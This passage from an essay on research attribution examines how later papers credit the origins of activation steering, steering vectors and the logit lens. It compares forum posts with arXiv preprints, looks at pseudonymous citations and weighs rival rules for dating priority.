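| *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | 2026 | Turner for "activation engineering"; Zou for "representation engineering" |
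| *Thinking in Different Spaces* | 2026 | Subramani first, then Turner, Rimsky and Zou |
| *From Weights to Activations* | 2026 | Turner for ActAdd; Rimsky for CAA |
| *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* | 2026 | Subramani and Turner together; Rimsky for paired prompts; Zou for representation engineering |
| Subramani | 2026 | Subramani's own papers of 2019 and 2022; Turner as later work |
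| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | 2026 | Subramani, Turner and Zou |
| *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* | 2026 | A separate reference each for ActAdd, CAA and representation engineering |
| Barez and colleagues | 2026 | Rimsky for steering with a difference of averages |

The GPT-2-XL post, where Turner's team first steered a language model, doesn't appear in the table. "Turner et al., 2023" normally refers to the August preprint, though it could in theory mean the post, which came out in May of that year. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* and Wu and colleagues both list the preprint by its later title.

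Wu and colleagues tried hardest to credit the forum. They wrote their appendix of "historical notes" partly in response to Saphra and Wiegreffe, to "properly cite where these ideas came from". They cite both of the March 2023 maze posts, even though a preprint on the maze work was available. But they leave out the GPT-2-XL post, so someone who learned the history from this appendix would think the forum's contribution was about mazes. They also write that interpretability researchers took up steering for AI safety "from late 2023", although Turner's team and Li's group had both done so by June of that year.

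Some of the credit now goes to the CAA paper. *In-Distribution Steering* cites Rimsky and colleagues for the definition of activation steering as well as for their way of computing the vectors. This takes little credit from Turner, who also co-wrote the CAA paper. David Udell, who wrote much of the GPT-2-XL post, did not co-write it.

Turner's team also gets credit for things it didn't do. According to *Thinking in Different Spaces*, the team showed that added vectors "reliably shift behavior" in honesty, sentiment and persona. Of these three, the team tested only sentiment in its paper.

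Some works credit Zou's group with a whole field, and others with a single algorithm. The thesis on unreliable vectors treats "activation engineering" and "representation engineering" as two names for the same field, and cites the people who proposed each. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* treats representation engineering as one of several algorithms. It finds the direction in which the differences between many pairs of activations vary most.

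Subramani claims credit for the term "steering vector", writing "We coin the term" about the 2022 paper. Under the original definition, a vector counted as a steering vector only if adding it made the model write one exact sentence, so the "Love" minus "Hate" vector wouldn't have qualified. Subramani accepts the looser use that is now common.

### How a paper absorbs the credit for a post

The two cases differ mainly because nostalgebraist never wrote a paper about the logit lens. Anyone describing its origin has to cite either the post or somebody who didn't invent it. Turner's team did write a paper, so other authors can credit them without mentioning the forum.

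Later researchers have good reasons to cite the paper rather than the original forum post. The paper has more systematic tests, a review of earlier work and, in the later versions, a more accurate account of the method's performance. But a reader who follows the reference won't see the comments on the post, including an early replication with mixed results. They also won't learn that Udell did much of the original writing, because the paper lists him fourth and most people shorten the list to "Turner et al."

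Convenience also affects who gets credit. The documentation for the software library *Tuned Lens* includes a request to cite the 2023 paper and a ready-made reference that users can copy into their own papers. Gurnee and colleagues also provide a reference for their work, which they published on Anthropic's website, and they put the site's name in the "journal" field. An informal publication can therefore be as easy to cite as a paper if its authors provide a reference.

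Even correct references can mislead readers about which work came first. Li's preprint came out in June 2023, Turner's in August and Zou's in October, but Wu and colleagues cite them as "Zou et al., 2023; Li et al., 2024; Turner et al., 2024", which makes Zou's look like the earliest. They dated Li's paper by the conference volume and Turner's by its revised version, both normal practice.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does the opposite, giving Turner's paper its October 2024 title but dating it 2023. Anyone who looks up that reference will find experiments on LLaMA-3, a model that didn't exist in 2023. ArXiv keeps every version of a paper, so readers can work out which results belong to which year, but few will check.

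### The same formula from four sources

Authors often take a reference from a survey or a recent paper instead of tracing the idea themselves. Steering with a difference of averages shows how much can depend on which one they read. The formula is:

*v* = average of *h*₊ − average of *h*₋

Here *h*₊ and *h*₋ are activations from examples with and without the quality you want. Suppose an activation is 5 and 9 in two examples with the quality, and 1 and 3 in two without it. The averages are 7 and 2, so the difference is 5. CAA first subtracts within each pair, which gives 4 and 6, and then averages these to get 5. The two calculations always agree when the examples come in pairs. With a single pair, the result is the ActAdd vector.

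Barez and colleagues credit this kind of steering to Rimsky's paper. *From Weights to Activations* cites a 2023 paper by Marks and Tegmark on true and false statements. Wu and colleagues cite the same paper in their main text, but in their appendix they trace the technique to Larsen and colleagues, who used it on image generators in 2016. Subramani writes that the 2022 paper on steering vectors proposed the technique.

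Each of these choices is defensible. Larsen's group worked with images. Subramani's group searched for one vector per sentence and averaged the results, whereas Marks and Tegmark, like Rimsky's group, averaged ordinary activations. But a student who reads only one of these works will probably copy its reference, and the student's readers may copy it again. Neel Nanda's guide probably spread its misplaced credit for activation patching in the same way.

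### Pseudonyms and pages that change

The usual reference format is designed for authors with surnames. *The Latin Substrate* capitalizes the pseudonym nostalgebraist, which makes it look like a surname. Kongmanee cites "technicalities and Stag, 2023", which a reader might take for two surnames. This works well enough, and an unusual pseudonym is at least easy to search for. But a citation to a pseudonym is of little use in a job application unless the author is willing to reveal their identity.

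Real names can also cause confusion. Nina Panickssery published the CAA paper as Nina Rimsky. *Thinking in Different Spaces* and the thesis on unreliable vectors cite it as "Panickssery et al.", while most of the other works cite it as "Rimsky et al." A newcomer could easily think these were two papers by different people.

Forum posts also change after people cite them. Nostalgebraist added new plots to the logit lens post, and readers can't tell from a reference to "nostalgebraist, 2020" which version the citing author read. Links can also break. Wu and colleagues link to the forum posts through a link-shortening service, so the links will stop working if the service closes, although readers could still find the posts by their titles.

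### Whose date counts?

In the argument under the GPT-2-XL post, Dan Hendrycks argued that an idea should be dated from its first full arXiv paper, because otherwise people would rush to post snippets. He added that conferences are stricter and count only published papers as prior work.

The other view is that credit belongs to whoever first stated the idea publicly, which would put Stable Diffusion users ahead of the task arithmetic paper. This view is closer to what most people mean when they ask who thought of something first. A forum post qualifies because it is dated and anyone can read it the day it appears.

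The two rules lead to different answers about Turner's team and Li's group, which both steered a language model by adding vectors they computed from contrasting examples.

| | First public statement | First full arXiv paper |
|---|---|---|
| Turner's team, activation addition | 13 May 2023 | 20 August 2023 |
| Li's group, inference-time intervention | June 2023 | June 2023 |
| Who came first | Turner's team | Li's group |

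Turner's team was first by a few weeks if the forum post counts, but Li's group was on arXiv more than two months earlier. Li's group also comes first under the conference rule, because its paper appeared at NeurIPS and no conference seems to have accepted the ActAdd paper. It is probably fairest to say, as Turner and colleagues do in their paper, that the two groups worked independently, since neither could have done the work in the few weeks between their announcements.

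Hendrycks's argument for the arXiv rule doesn't fit this case very well. The GPT-2-XL post included measurements, code and a literature review, so it was much more than a snippet. The team then spent three months turning it into a preprint, partly to do the careful work that Hendrycks wanted to encourage, and under his rule they lost priority because of the delay.

But the first public statement can be a poor guide to credit too. Turner had already described the "niceness vector" in March 2023, without showing that it would work. If a description is enough, Turner's team was first by about three months, and anybody who posts a long list of guesses can later claim credit for the ones that come true. It seems better to count from the first public evidence that other people could check, which for activation addition is the post of 13 May.

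The exact wording of the claim can matter more than the rule. Li's group trained a small classifier for each attention head to decide which heads to change, so Turner's team might still have been the first to steer a language model from contrasting prompts with no training at all. If the claim is only that someone steered a language model by adding a difference between two vectors, then Subramani and colleagues were first under either rule. In 2022 they used this formula on a small GPT-2:

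*h*′ = *h* + *λ*(*z*₊ − *z*₋)

It has the same form as activation addition. Here *λ* is the strength, and *z*₊ and *z*₋ are the averages of the group's vectors for positive and negative sentences. In one of their examples, the vector changed nothing at a strength of 1, but at 1.5 it turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty".

Subramani now writes that this showed "for the first time" that one can steer a model towards a concept while it runs. That claim is too strong unless it refers only to adding a fixed vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* traces steering back to Plug and Play Language Models, a 2020 method that adjusts a model's activations using a separate classifier.

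Authors don't follow the arXiv rule consistently. Under that rule, nostalgebraist would have no date for the logit lens, yet Kongmanee, in an arXiv preprint, says that nostalgebraist introduced it. The Jacobian lens would have the same problem. Anthropic announced it on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models* and published the full paper on its own website. Few researchers would insist that a method from a large AI company doesn't count until it reaches arXiv, and a forum author with equally good evidence could reasonably ask for the same treatment.
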